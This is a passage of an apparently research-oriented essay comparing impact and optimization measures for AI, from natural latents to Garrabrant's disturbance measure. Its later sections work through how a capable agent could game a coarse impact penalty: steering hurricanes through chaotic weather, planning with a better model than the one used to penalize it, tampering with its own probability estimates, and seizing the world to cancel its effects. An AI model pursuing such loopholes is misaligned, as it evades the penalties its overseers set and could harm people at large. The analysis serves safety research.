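A numerical score might select one grouping from those that pass. Shalizi and Moore score a description by the share of its information that helps predict its own future. For a cubic centimeter of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, specifying the energy takes 33.3 bits, and 28.9 of them help predict the energy a millisecond later, which gives a score of 0.87. Specifying the microstate takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of them help predict the microstate a nanosecond later. Temperature and pressure therefore deserve their special status in physics. But any variable that never changes gets a perfect score of 1, so the highest-scoring grouping could easily be one that no action affects.

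Erik Hoel has made the stronger claim that a large-scale description can contain more information about causes and effects than a complete small-scale one. He calls this causal emergence. He measures the information with effective information, the number of bits that the initial state gives about the final state when all initial states are equally likely. If this were right, one could choose the grouping with the highest effective information.

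The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects to the way the score handles probabilities. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, he works through a system with eight microstates. States 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads to itself. The natural grouping puts states 1 to 7 in cell A and state 8 in cell B.

| Description | Initial probabilities | Information about the final state |
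|---|---|---|
| Eight microstates | 1/8 each | 0.54 bits |
| Two cells | 1/2 each | 1 bit |
| Two cells | 7/8 for A, 1/8 for B | 0.54 bits |

The cells appear to be more informative only because state 8 is four times as likely in the second row as in the first. The advantage disappears when the probabilities match, as in the third row. The microstate always predicts at least as well as the cell, because anyone who knows the microstate can work out the cell.

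Hoel argues in his defense that the probabilities describe how an experimenter, or nature, intervenes on the system, and that some interventions might make the cells equally likely. Aaronson answers that unknown interventions could produce many other distributions. He seems right that Hoel's score does not show that large-scale descriptions contain extra information. Someone also still has to choose the interventions before using the score to select a grouping.

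### What reaches distant places

John Wentworth, who raised the problem of the ghosts, has proposed that a good summary of something keeps the information that is relevant far away from it. A few microns from a transistor in a computer chip, only whether it is on or off matters, not its exact voltage. A star's mass, position and momentum affect a distant star, but the churning of its plasma does not, much as Earth's weather does not affect its orbit. In general, if X is the detailed state of an object, many noisy variables lie between X and anything far away, so only the information in some summary f(X) reaches that far. Wentworth also imagines a universe without this property, which works like a cryptographic hash function. Nearly every detail there depends on nearly every other, and nobody could predict anything without knowing almost everything.

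Chaos helps here. If each collision between billiard balls magnifies an error thirtyfold, seven collisions magnify it about 22 billion times. The exact starting positions soon become irrelevant for practical purposes, but the number of balls on the table still matters.

Wentworth also concludes that an agent that cares only about distant things has a reason to control f(X) but not the rest of X. Agents with very different goals would therefore compete for the same large-scale variables. This may be part of why a few random rewards were enough to protect the box in the attainable utility preservation experiments. But it does not resolve Krakovna's worry about rewards for particular arrangements of air molecules, because the argument does not apply to goals about the details themselves.

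*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines a good summary by two conditions. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain what an observer sees. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world, such as two well-separated chunks of gas in a container, and let Λ be a latent that might summarize what they have in common.

- Mediation: once we know Λ, learning about one part tells us nothing more about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
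- Redundancy: either part is enough to determine Λ by itself. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

A latent that meets both conditions is called a natural latent. For the gas, the natural latent is the temperature, at least approximately. One can measure the temperature in either chunk, and chaos scrambles the molecules so thoroughly that the chunks have almost nothing else in common.

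Suppose for simplicity that the gas is equally likely to be hot or cold, and that each chunk has one other detail, settled by its own coin toss. A summary has to score zero in both columns of this table.

| Summary | Bits the chunks still share once we know it | Bits of it that the less informative chunk leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Temperature | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature and the first chunk's detail | 0 | 1 |
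| Everything about both chunks | 0 | 1 |

Unlike lumpability, the two conditions together reject both extremes. The empty summary fails mediation, and the complete description fails redundancy.

The two conditions also allow only one grouping. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. A redundant latent can be worked out from either part alone, so it contains only information the parts share, and a mediating latent has to contain all the information they share. If two latents both satisfy both conditions, each therefore determines the other, so they are the same grouping under different labels.

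The paper's main result concerns translation between agents that use different concepts. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. If the first agent's latent is natural, the second agent's latent always determines it. This is guaranteed only for natural latents, because the second agent could use X₁ or X₂ itself as its latent, and only a latent that satisfies redundancy can be worked out from either one.

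The theorems still hold approximately when their conditions are only approximately met. In a worked example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

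This is the strongest case for groupings that nobody has to choose, but it has two gaps. A natural latent does not always exist, and an exact one exists only if the two parts obey a strict constraint, such as having equal temperatures, and are otherwise independent. The proof also assumes that the agents already agree on how to divide their observations into X₁ and X₂, and different divisions can give different latents.

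In the four-state chain, whether a grouping gives a natural latent depends on which variables we choose. Let X₁ be the state now and X₂ the state ten steps later. The obvious candidate for a natural latent is the starting pair, {1,2} or {3,4}. It fails redundancy badly, even though the grouping is perfectly lumpable, because X₂ leaves 0.99 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the starting pair. If the system left its pair with probability 0.001 per step instead of 0.1, and moved around within each pair as quickly as before, at most 0.08 bits would remain, and the pair would be a good approximate natural latent. But if X₂ were the state 10,000 steps later, it would be almost independent of X₁ even in this slower chain, and the empty summary would satisfy both conditions almost perfectly.

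An impact measure based on natural latents would depend on the same choice. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are photographs of a room taken at the same moment from opposite corners, and both clearly show whether the vase is intact. If they have a natural latent, it must include the condition of the vase, because a natural latent contains everything that both parts reveal on their own. Now suppose X₁ is the room today and X₂ is the room a year later, after someone has swept up the pieces and bought a new vase. X₂ may contain no trace of the breakage, so the natural latent would leave it out. Using every possible pair of parts would avoid this choice, but it would bring back far too many variables. For example, any two neighboring cubic centimeters of air share a local temperature and a slight draft, and an agent changes both by walking past.

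## How the grouping changes measured optimization

Unlike an impact measure, an optimization measure starts from a preference ordering. Any realistic ordering already groups microstates, because people are indifferent between most of them. An intact vase is equally good whichever way the air around it moves. The formula determines whether this grouping keeps irrelevant detail out of the score.

### Counting outcomes or adding up their probabilities

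Yudkowsky published a first version of his measure in *Optimization* (2008), a few weeks before *Measuring Optimization Power*. He gives the example of a Toyota Corolla. Only a tiny share of the ways to arrange its roughly 10²⁹ atoms would make a car, and even fewer would make one as good. The counting form of the measure is the negative base-2 logarithm of the share of listed outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. The probability form replaces that share with the probability of doing at least as well under a default distribution p, with no optimizer at work. The two forms agree when every listed outcome is equally likely under p.

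Suppose a robot has to keep a vase from falling off a shaky shelf, and it succeeds. If the possible outcomes are "intact" and "broken", the robot has achieved the better of two outcomes, which scores 1 bit in the counting form. Splitting "broken" into seven patterns of shards makes "intact" the best of eight outcomes and raises the score to 3 bits, although the robot did nothing different and nobody cares how the shards would have fallen. Splitting "intact" into seven handle directions instead lowers the score to 0.19 bits, because seven of the eight outcomes are now equally good.

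The probability form doesn't have this problem. If the vase had a 1/4 chance of surviving without the robot, keeping it intact scores −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. The chance of an intact vase is still 1/4 however the other 3/4 is divided among the seven shard patterns. The same holds for any outcome x, because the outcomes at least as good as x make up a fixed set of microstates, and cutting that set into smaller pieces doesn't change its total probability.

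A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave a more extreme case, in which the top-ranked outcome is "the laws of physics continue unbroken" and below it are a huge number of ways of breaking them. The counting form then gives a very high score to anything that doesn't break those laws. The probability form gives it a score of zero, since the other outcomes were never going to happen.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) still counts every state equally. It models researchers who deploy an agent if its values differ from human values in at most a share β of all states. The paper proves that when people regard no state as perfect, an agent that would bring about the worst outcome can pass this test exactly when β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. In its example, a railroad junction with two switches has four states,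 one of which is a crash. If β is 1/4, an agent can pass by agreeing with people about the other three states, even if it ranks the crash first.

If the researchers also recorded whether a signal lamp was warm or cold, there would be eight states and the threshold would drop to 1/8, since the agent would only have to misjudge a crash with a warm lamp. The finer list matters here because an agent might prefer a crash with a warm lamp or one with a cold lamp, even though people regard the two as equally bad. A grouping based on preferences applies only to the agent that has those preferences.

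### Slight preferences and risky choices

The probability form ignores detail only among equally preferred outcomes. Suppose the vase's owner prefers the handle to point toward the room, which it does half the time by default. An intact vase with its handle pointing that way now scores 3 bits instead of 2, however slight the preference, because an ordering shows which outcome is better but not by how much.

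Ranking every arrangement of the air molecules adds little to the score on average, provided nobody steers the air. The chance of doing at least as well by default is then spread evenly between 0 and 1/4, and the average score rises by 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits. Likewise, 30 random coin tosses score only about 1.44 bits on average if a strict ranking of the sequences is fixed beforehand. An agent with no influence at all therefore gets a positive score on average.

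Ignoring the size of a preference matters more when outcomes are uncertain. Alex Altair, who studies formal definitions of optimization, gave an example in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. Five states run from A, the worst, to E, the best. One action leads to B with probability 30% and D with probability 70%. Another leads to A with probability 40% and E with probability 60%. The ordering alone does not determine which action is better. If all five states are equally likely by default, the first action scores 1.02 bits on average and the second scores 1.39. The second scores higher even if A is the end of the world and E is barely better than D.

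### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, an alignment researcher, proposed a measure that uses a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number, instead of a bare ordering. As MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel report it, the proposal starts with a goal-neutral measure of how much an action disturbs the world, for which they use KL divergence. The agent gets credit only for the least disturbance that could have produced an equally good result. If p is the default distribution and pₐ is the distribution after action a, the score is

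min D(p‖p′), over all distributions p′ with E[u] under p′ at least as high as under pₐ

Any further disturbance is wasted motion. (If the action lowers expected utility, the score is negative, and its size is the least disturbance of pₐ that would restore the default level.)

Statisticians solve the same minimization when they try to work out which of several slot machines pays best. Write c for the expected utility that p′ has to reach. *Best arm identification in rare events* (2023) gives the solution as

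p′(x) / p(x) = 1 / (1 + λ(c − u(x)))

where λ is a number that makes the expected utility of p′ exactly c. The outcome x enters the right-hand side only through its utility, so any two equally good outcomes have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor.

Moving a little probability from one outcome to another shows why. Adding probability to outcome x in p′ reduces the divergence at a rate of p(x)/p′(x). If two equally good outcomes had different rates, moving probability to the one with the higher rate would reduce the divergence without changing the expected utility, so p′ would not be the minimum. Between outcomes of unequal utility, the rates can differ only in proportion to the difference in utility, so p/p′ is a straight-line function of u. Its average under p′ must be 1 because the probabilities in p add up to 1, which gives the formula.

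*Asymptotic optimality theory of confidence intervals of the mean* (2025) expresses the minimum as the largest value, over the allowed λ, of the average of log(1 + λ(c − u)) under p. Calculating it requires only the default probability of each level of utility, so extra detail among equally good outcomes doesn't change the score. If no outcome with the highest possible utility has any default probability, the solution may add some probability to such outcomes, but how it divides this probability among them makes no difference.

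For the vase, let u be 1 if it is intact and 0 if it is broken, and suppose the robot raises the chance of an intact vase from 1/4 to 3/4. The probability changes by a factor of 3 for "intact" and 1/3 for "broken", so the score is ¼ log₂(1/3) + ¾ log₂ 3 = 0.79 bits. If "broken" consists of seven equally likely shard patterns, the probability of each pattern drops from 3/28 to 1/28 and the score stays at 0.79 bits.

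Suppose the robot also has a side effect nobody cares about. When the vase does break, it now breaks in one particular pattern half the time. The table compares the measures, and its first two columns show the score for an intact vase.

| Outcomes on the list | Counting form | Probability form | Garrabrant's measure | Raw disturbance, D(p‖pₐ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, broken | 1 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
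| Intact, seven shard patterns | 3 | 2 | 0.79 | 1.10 |

The extra 0.31 bits in the last column are wasted motion. Garrabrant's measure also handles slight preferences better than the probability form. If having the handle in the right place is worth a thousandth as much as having the vase intact, a robot that always puts it there gains only about 0.001 bits.

The direction of the divergence gives the measure a different weakness. D(p‖p′) is an average over what would have happened by default, so it mostly reflects how thoroughly the agent has ruled out the default outcomes and depends little on how rare the good outcome was. The last column of the next table shows the reverse divergence, D(p′‖p).

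| Chance of the good outcome by default | Chance with the agent | Garrabrant's measure | Reversed divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 3 in 4 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 2 | 0.99 | 4.0 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 13.9 |
| 1 in 4 | certain | infinite | 2 |

Garrabrant's measure gives almost the same score for raising a one-in-a-billion chance to one half as for raising a 1-in-1,024 chance to one half, though the first seems a much greater feat. It also gives an infinite score to any agent that makes the best outcome certain. Reversing the divergence fixes both problems and makes the last row match the probability form. It also keeps the grouping by utility, because the least disturbance in this direction multiplies each p(x) by e^(k·u(x)) for some number k and rescales the total to 1, so the factor again depends only on utility. Cross and colleagues use this reweighting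 as an example of an optimizer, with k as its power.

### Disturbance without a preference

An impact measure has no utility function to tell it which differences are waste, so it has to use the raw disturbance. Suppose there are 2²⁰ equally likely weather patterns, a little over a million, and an agent makes one of them certain. The divergence D(pₐ‖p) is log₂ 2²⁰ = 20 bits, whichever pattern it is. (D(p‖pₐ) would be infinite, because pₐ rules out all the other patterns.)

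Now suppose the patterns are sorted into two cells, "storm" and "no storm", and 1 pattern in 1,024 is a storm. If the agent's pattern is a storm, the divergence computed over the cells is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If it isn't, the divergence is log₂(1,024/1,023), or about 0.0014 bits.

| What the agent makes certain | Exact patterns | Storm or no storm | Bits that the cells discard |
|---|---|---|---|
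| One pattern with a storm | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| One pattern without a storm | 20 | 0.0014 | 19.9986 |
| A storm, with its pattern left to chance | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Grouping can only ever lower the score, or leave it as it is. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which Mendez (2014), in *Information Theory with Applications*, states for any two distributions P and Q and any division of the outcomes into cells A₁ to Aₜ:

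D(P‖Q) ≥ Σ P(Aᵢ) log(P(Aᵢ)/Q(Aᵢ))

The number of bits lost by grouping outcomes into cells is the average divergence between P and Q within each cell. The two sides are therefore equal exactly when P and Q have the same relative probabilities within every cell with nonzero probability under P. This happens in the third row, where all storm patterns are still equally likely.

The inequality also shows why irrelevant detail doesn't affect Garrabrant's measure. If we redistribute the probability of any p′ within each level of utility in the same proportions as p, the expected utility doesn't change and the divergence cannot rise. We can therefore find the minimum by considering only the total probability at each level of utility.

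*Data Processing Inequalities* explains that the inequality also holds for noisy processing, so it limits what an agent can achieve at a distance. Suppose an agent can influence the weather only by sending ten binary signals, which are random by default. Any fixed string differs from the default by 10 bits, so its effect on the weather can't exceed 10 bits, however chaotic the atmosphere is. If the agent knows which string to send, that is just enough to raise a storm's probability from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. If the default is silence, sending any string gives an infinite divergence, and the limit disappears.

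The inequality determines which way coarsening changes measured impact, but the formula doesn't determine how coarse the cells should be. The user has to supply the cells, or something that implies them, such as the auxiliary rewards in attainable utility preservation.

The same is true of measures of power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) divides outcomes into k blocks, each a goal that a person might have. For a single choice, it squares the highest probability with which the person can bring about each block, adds up the squares and takes the base-2 logarithm. Someone who can bring about any block with certainty scores log₂ k. That is 1 bit if the goals are an intact vase and a broken one, and 3 bits if the goals are an intact vase and each of the seven shard patterns. Someone with no influence over the weather scores −20 bits if every exact pattern is a goal,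 but only about −0.003 bits if the goals are "storm" and "no storm".

An optimization measure groups outcomes into cells by preference. In *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation*, for example, the macrostate of a configuration consists of all the configurations that are at least as good. If people want to avoid storms and are otherwise indifferent to the weather, their preference defines two cells, storm and no storm, without anyone having to list variables.

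Scoring an agent's actions against human preferences would not turn the probability form into an impact measure. An agent that makes a storm certain scores zero, the same as with no optimization, because every other outcome is at least as good. Garrabrant's measure gives this agent a score of −10 bits, whose size is the least disturbance needed to get back to the default level of safety. The absolute value of Garrabrant's measure would behave much like an impact measure with well-chosen cells, but it would require a human utility function, which impact measures were supposed to make unnecessary.

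### Where the default comes from

The probability form and Garrabrant's measure both avoid arbitrary lists by relying on p. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that working out the default distribution is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a good p would reflect this. But constructing such a p requires already knowing what makes some results harder to achieve than others, which is close to what the measure was supposed to reveal.

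Other commenters disliked the idea that optimization depends on anyone's probabilities. They argued that someone who understands an agent completely is never surprised by what it does, so to that person the agent isn't an optimizer. One reply gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. Suppose its owner believes the room would have only a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy without the robot. If the robot tidies the room, it scores 11 bits. Learning how the robot works doesn't reduce the score, because p describes what would happen to the room without the robot. The score rises if the owner becomes more certain that the room would have stayed untidy.

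The reply answers the complaint about surprise, though p still depends on what the owner believes about a world that never happened. The same commenter suggested avoiding this with an experiment that records what happens to the messy room with the robot, then sets up the same mess again and records what happens without it. Nobody could do this for microstates, since no exact state would ever recur. But the measure requires only the frequency of tidy rooms, and the preference already defines which rooms count as tidy. Confirming a probability of 1 in 2,048 would still take thousands of trials.

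The experimenter also has to decide what "without the robot" includes. If a housemate would tidy up half the time when the robot didn't, the robot's measured optimization falls from 11 bits to 1, which is a valid measure of what it adds to the household. Leaving the housemate out of the experiment brings the figure back to 11 bits, which is also valid but measures what the robot adds to an empty room.

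*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) makes this choice explicit by deriving p from a reference agent, which could be one that does nothing. The choice of reference can matter as much as the list of outcomes did in the counting form. Suppose a friend drives you to the airport through ten intersections, with three possible turns at each and only one route that works. Arriving scores log₂ 3¹⁰, or almost 16 bits, compared with a driver who turns at random, but close to zero compared with any other local driver. Yudkowsky noted a similar effect in *Measuring Optimization Power*. People give little credit for solutions they find obvious, even if a chimpanzee could hardly find them, because they take a certain level of intelligence for granted.

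A preference therefore determines which outcomes to group together, but the modeller still has to estimate how likely each group would have been by default. The logarithm softens disagreements about these probabilities, since estimates that differ by a factor of two give results only one bit apart. For very rare events, estimates can easily differ by a factor of a thousand, which makes a difference of about 10 bits.

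A high score is also weaker evidence of an optimizer than it seems. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that if any optimizer in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, a result worth 10 bits is evidence that no optimizer was involved, even though the chance of that result happening by default was less than one in a thousand.

Altair hopes to do without a subjective distribution by using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a full description of a state. An ice cube has a shorter description than the same amount of liquid water, whatever anyone believes about it. He suggests that a system is objectively being optimized when its complexity falls, though he was still working out the mathematics. But in a deterministic, reversible world, the exact state at any time follows from the state at any other time, the laws of physics and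 the time between them, so the complexity of the whole can hardly change. It can fall in one part only if the disorder goes somewhere else, such as into the photon that carries waste heat away from Yudkowsky's switch, so someone would have to choose which part to measure.

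## Whether a capable agent can exploit the grouping

Every grouping discards some differences between worlds, so an agent can control those differences without penalty. An agent that disturbs the world by accident will seldom benefit from this, but one that plans will look for the least penalized way to get what it wants. It could send its influence through chaotic systems such as the weather, take control of the world to keep the macro-variables where they would have been, or do harm that leaves every macro-variable unchanged.

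### Steering through chaos

People deal with butterfly effects by taking responsibility only for what they can easily predict. In *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Krakovna gives the example of someone who takes a different route to work and so changes who is born. She warns that an AI that is likewise not held responsible for butterfly effects might cause them deliberately. Unlike a commuter, a capable AI might be able to work out which route leads to which child.

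The hurricane-making agent that Arbital describes exploits the opposite fault. It already incurs the maximum penalty for disturbing the atmosphere, whereas Krakovna's agent incurs none. In both cases, steering the outcome doesn't change the penalty.

Daniel Filan turned Arbital's example into a test that designers can apply to any impact measure. In *Test cases for impact regularisation methods*, an AI has to cool a data center, and whatever it does will change where hurricanes strike but not how many there are. If it cools the building normally, the hurricanes hit empty land of little value. It could instead send them into industrial countries, which would then emit less greenhouse gas and make the building easier to cool. The number of hurricanes is the same under both plans, so the macro-variables have to include where they strike to distinguish the two. In a companion case, the AI can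 cool the building by starting an ice age, which moves the air molecules no more than ordinary cooling does, but which average temperatures alone are enough to detect.

Suppose an agent wants to steer a point that moves around a circle under the doubling map. The agent knows the starting point to within 2⁻³⁰ and can push it forward or backward by up to 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth of the circle. Each step doubles both the effect of the push and the agent's uncertainty. By step 20, the largest push has moved the point by 2²⁰ × 2⁻²⁰ = 1, a full circle, so the agent can put the point anywhere, with an uncertainty of only 2²⁰ × 2⁻³⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰, about a thousandth of the circle.

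For example, a point that starts at 0.2 is back at 0.2 at step 20 if the agent doesn't move it. To have it at 0.7 at step 20 instead, the agent pushes it by 0.5 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.00000048, at the start.

| Steps between the push and the target | Farthest the agent can move the point (full circle = 1) | Uncertainty about where it lands |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.00003 |
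| 20 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 25 | 32 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 1,024 | 1 |

The agent can therefore steer the outcome only if it acts between about 20 and 30 steps ahead. With fewer steps, the push has too little time to grow, and at 30 steps the agent's own uncertainty covers the whole circle, so it cannot aim.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses this kind of limit to dismiss some stories about AI takeover. In one, an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, which starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with nanofactories killing everyone. No intelligence could predict such a chain, because part of it will depend on a chaotic system.

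That is a good argument against one tiny push with a distant goal, but it is weaker against an agent that keeps measuring and correcting. AI Impacts also notes that people can partly control the weather, such as by seeding clouds, as long as they adjust their actions every day. In the doubling map, if an agent measures the point again every ten steps, its error grows from 2⁻³⁰ to at most 2⁻²⁰ between measurements, which is just small enough for one push to cancel. The agent can therefore keep the point close to a chosen path indefinitely.

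### Moving storms in simulations

Recent weather research gives some idea of whether the atmosphere would allow this. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) looked for extreme storms that have never happened but could, which is useful for emergency planning. They started with the weather of 22 September 2022, when Hurricane Fiona was moving north toward Nova Scotia, and searched for a small change that would produce a storm like Sandy, the 2012 hurricane that turned west and struck the East Coast of the United States.

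They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with learned corrections. Its design makes it possible to calculate how a forecast would respond to a change in any of the starting values. The search repeated these steps 1,000 times:

1. Run the forecast for 48 hours.
2. Calculate how each starting value affects the pressure near the place where Sandy came ashore.
3. Adjust the starting values slightly to lower that pressure, with a penalty for moving too far from the real weather.

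Without the changes, the model produced a storm near Nova Scotia with a central pressure of 976 hectopascals (hPa). With them, the storm turned sharply west and reached 919 hPa off the mid-Atlantic coast, lower than Sandy's 940. Hakim and Agrawal also tried 1,000 random changes of similar average size, and none produced a storm close to that strength. The search also worked for four other hurricanes, producing storms of 922 to 936 hPa within two to four days.

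The comparison with random changes matters most for impact measures. A random disturbance of this size would hardly affect the probability of a second Sandy, so a predictive measure would rightly ignore it, but a carefully chosen disturbance of the same size produces the storm. The size of an action is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe to exempt.

However, these changes were far larger than the flap of a wing. They deepened Fiona by 8 hPa at the start and shifted a trough in the jet stream, which became about as cold as any that weather balloons over Virginia had recorded at that time of year. They also altered the whole starting state at once, which nobody could do outside a computer. The model's grid boxes are roughly 300 kilometers wide, too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. Finer versions of the model still gave a storm of 927 to 929 hPa from the same starting state,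 but Hakim and Agrawal have not yet tested that state in a traditional high-resolution model.

In *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, Huang, Liu and Lall (2026) propose steering real storms with small, well-timed pushes to the atmosphere several days before a disaster. They tested the idea in Aurora, a deep-learning model of the Earth system. They looked for places upstream of the event where nearby air trajectories were separating fastest, then warmed and moistened the air once at two or three of those places.

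| Simulated event | Effect of the pushes |
|---|---|
| Hurricane Sandy, 2012 | Track moved by about 322 km, with pushes seven days before landfall |
| Texas freeze, 2021 | Coldest point about 10 °C less extreme |
| Atmospheric river (a band of moist air that brings heavy rain), 2022 | About 5% less water vapor carried |

The pushes warmed the air by 7 to 10 °C, which is small only in comparison with the storm. Huang and colleagues suggest cloud seeding or lasers that guide lightning, but how to deliver the energy remains an open problem. They also report that control takes less than 2% of a system's energy, but this figure comes from two very simple models by Lorenz, so it is weak evidence about the atmosphere. *Targeted Adaptive Chaos Control of Regimes and Eddy Strength* (2025) describes the method used on those models, which is to estimate how fast differences are growing at each moment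 to decide when to push. Physics World's *Weather could be controlled by making tiny changes to chaotic system* covers similar work by two scientists in Japan, who also still needed to test their idea in more realistic models.

*Turning chaotic sensitivity from a bug into a feature* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the proposal needs early pushes to be cheap and good predictions to have a chance of working. The AI forecasting system Pangu hardly amplified small disturbances, which makes it a poor guide to what a push would do. Aurora may be equally poor, so there is reason to be cautious about its results.

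Real storms also have a window like the one in the doubling map. *Filtering weather dynamics to find locations of change* (2026), a news article from the American Institute of Physics, describes a method by Yusuke Imoto and Tomoo Yokoyama for finding when and where a storm is most sensitive. They applied it retrospectively to Dolphin, a tropical storm off Japan in 2020. Yokoyama says the method can show when it is too late for a small intervention to change the outcome. Hakim and Agrawal found something similar when they gave their search only 12 hours. Fiona stayed close to its usual track, and the search created a second storm on the coast instead.

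This makes it unsafe to assume that chaos would stop an agent from steering a hurricane if it had better forecasts and could intervene in many places. It doesn't show that anyone can do so today.

### Whose predictions to use

An agent that steers has to predict what its push will do, so a penalty that uses the agent's own probabilities still covers steering. In the doubling map, the agent that pushes the point from 0.2 to 0.7 raises its own probability of finding the point in the upper half at step 20 from 0 to 1, the largest difference possible.

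But the same agent also foresees the effects of innocent actions. Suppose it delivers a parcel and in doing so happens to push the point by the same 0.00000048. The agent knows that this too will put the point in the upper half, so the delivery gets the same score as the deliberate push. Any measure that depends only on an action and its consequences would score the two pushes equally, because they are physically identical.

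Armstrong accepted in 2012 that a capable agent might be unable to do anything useful. If an AI could predict how its own success would move the Dow Jones average, he wrote, it would detect a large deviation and output nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a more general version of the problem. People might report and discuss the mere fact that an AI had done something, which could affect economic policy, philosophy and the future development of AI. If the AI can predict such effects, there may be no safe setting of μ, the weight on the penalty, because the AI would either do nothing or have a large impact.

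Using a weaker observer's predictions makes the agent useful again. An observer who knows the starting point only to within 2⁻¹⁰ gives the upper half a probability of 0.5 with or without the push, so the parcel incurs no penalty, but neither does the steering. The table gives the change in the probability of the upper half at step 20 under four arrangements.

| Agent's own forecasts | Predictions used for the penalty | Accidental push from the parcel | Same push, made deliberately |
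|---|---|---|---|
| Good | The agent's own | 1 | 1 |
| Good | A weaker observer's | 0 | 0 |
| Poor | The agent's own | 0 | The agent cannot aim |
| Good | A weaker observer's, with knowledge of what the agent wants | 0 | 0.5 |

The loophole is in the second row, where the agent plans with a better model than the one used to penalize it. The third row corresponds to the easiest solution Krakovna could see, which was to restrict the agent's ability to model the effects of its actions, though she thought this would obviously make the agent less useful. The restriction has to cover everything the agent uses for planning, including forecasts it could get from someone else.

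The penalty R also has to remain effective over time. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the AI calculates R with its own probability estimates, so it could change R by altering the part of itself that makes those estimates or the data that part receives. One can argue that an AI committed to low impact would not want to do this, but they do not find the argument fully reassuring.

The fourth row uses an observer who knows little about the weather but a lot about the agent. Armstrong compared facing a superintelligent AI to playing chess against the computer Deep Blue. He could predict little about the game except that he would lose. Similarly, an observer who cannot predict any particular push can still predict that the point will end up in the upper half, if they know that a capable agent wants it there. They would not predict this of an agent that only wants to deliver a parcel.

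This arrangement gives the right scores, but designers have to find out what the agent wants. Filan was most enthusiastic about methods of this type, which would look inside a system to see whether it is deliberately optimizing a part of the world it should not care about. He thought they might require several philosophical advances in understanding what thoughts refer to, and a better understanding of optimization. Designers who could reliably read an agent's aims would also have less need for an impact measure.

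Arbital suggests a more modest use for a measure based on the agent's own predictions. The agent could list the largest effects of its plan and ask its operators about them, instead of treating every foreseen effect as a reason not to act. The operators of the parcel robot would then learn about the hurricane before it happened. This works only if the list is short enough to read and the agent has no incentive to influence which effects the operators approve. An agent that is penalized for unapproved effects has that incentive.

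Small predictable effects can also add up. Filan is not sure that Armstrong and Levinstein are right to count the breakfast that tips a close election as low impact. He worries that an agent that influences many close calls could put too much selection pressure on important features of the world. Suppose an agent raises its chance of getting its way from 50% to 52% in each of 10,000 close decisions. The expected number that go its way then rises from 5,000 to 5,200, an increase of four standard deviations. Designers could detect this pattern with a macro-variable that counts the decisions that go the agent's way, but they cannot define that variable without knowing which way the agent wants each decision to go.

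### Holding the world on course

The agent with the parcel could also make the delivery and then immediately push the point back, so that everything continues as if nothing had happened. This is harmless on a circle, but in the real world an agent would need control over nearly everything its effects could reach to cancel them all.

Yudkowsky raised this objection in 2012, in reply to Armstrong's proposal. He predicted that an AI with a coarse-grained impact penalty would end up deploying nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel butterfly effects and force the macro-variables onto the path they would have followed if the AI had never existed. Weighting some cells more than others would not help. In his view, telling an AI to minimize a huge penalty over the state of the world is an obvious way to build something that exerts a great deal of power.

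Armstrong agreed that this could happen if none of the macro-variables detected the nanotechnology and if the penalty averaged deviations over time. He thought it much less likely if the penalty used the largest deviation at any moment. Suppose an AI evaluates plans over a century. The table gives the deviation from doing nothing that it predicts for each plan.

| Plan | First year | Each later year | Average | Largest |
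|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make paperclips, with unpredictable effects on the weather | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Make paperclips, with effects on the weather that the AI foresees | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.9 |
| Make paperclips, seize the world and cancel every later effect | 0.5 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

Armstrong's reply works for an AI that cannot foresee its effects on the weather. Taking the average makes seizing the world look better than leaving it alone (0.005 against 0.01), and taking the maximum reverses this. Such an AI also has little to cancel, because storms are equally likely with and without it.

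If an AI can foresee the effects, seizing the world has a penalty of 0.5 even under the maximum, while making the paperclips and leaving the world alone has a penalty of 0.9. The AI therefore never makes the paperclips without seizing the world. Armstrong expected such an AI to do nothing, and it will if μ is high enough. If the paperclips are worth 1, the threshold is μ = 2, and below that the AI seizes the world.

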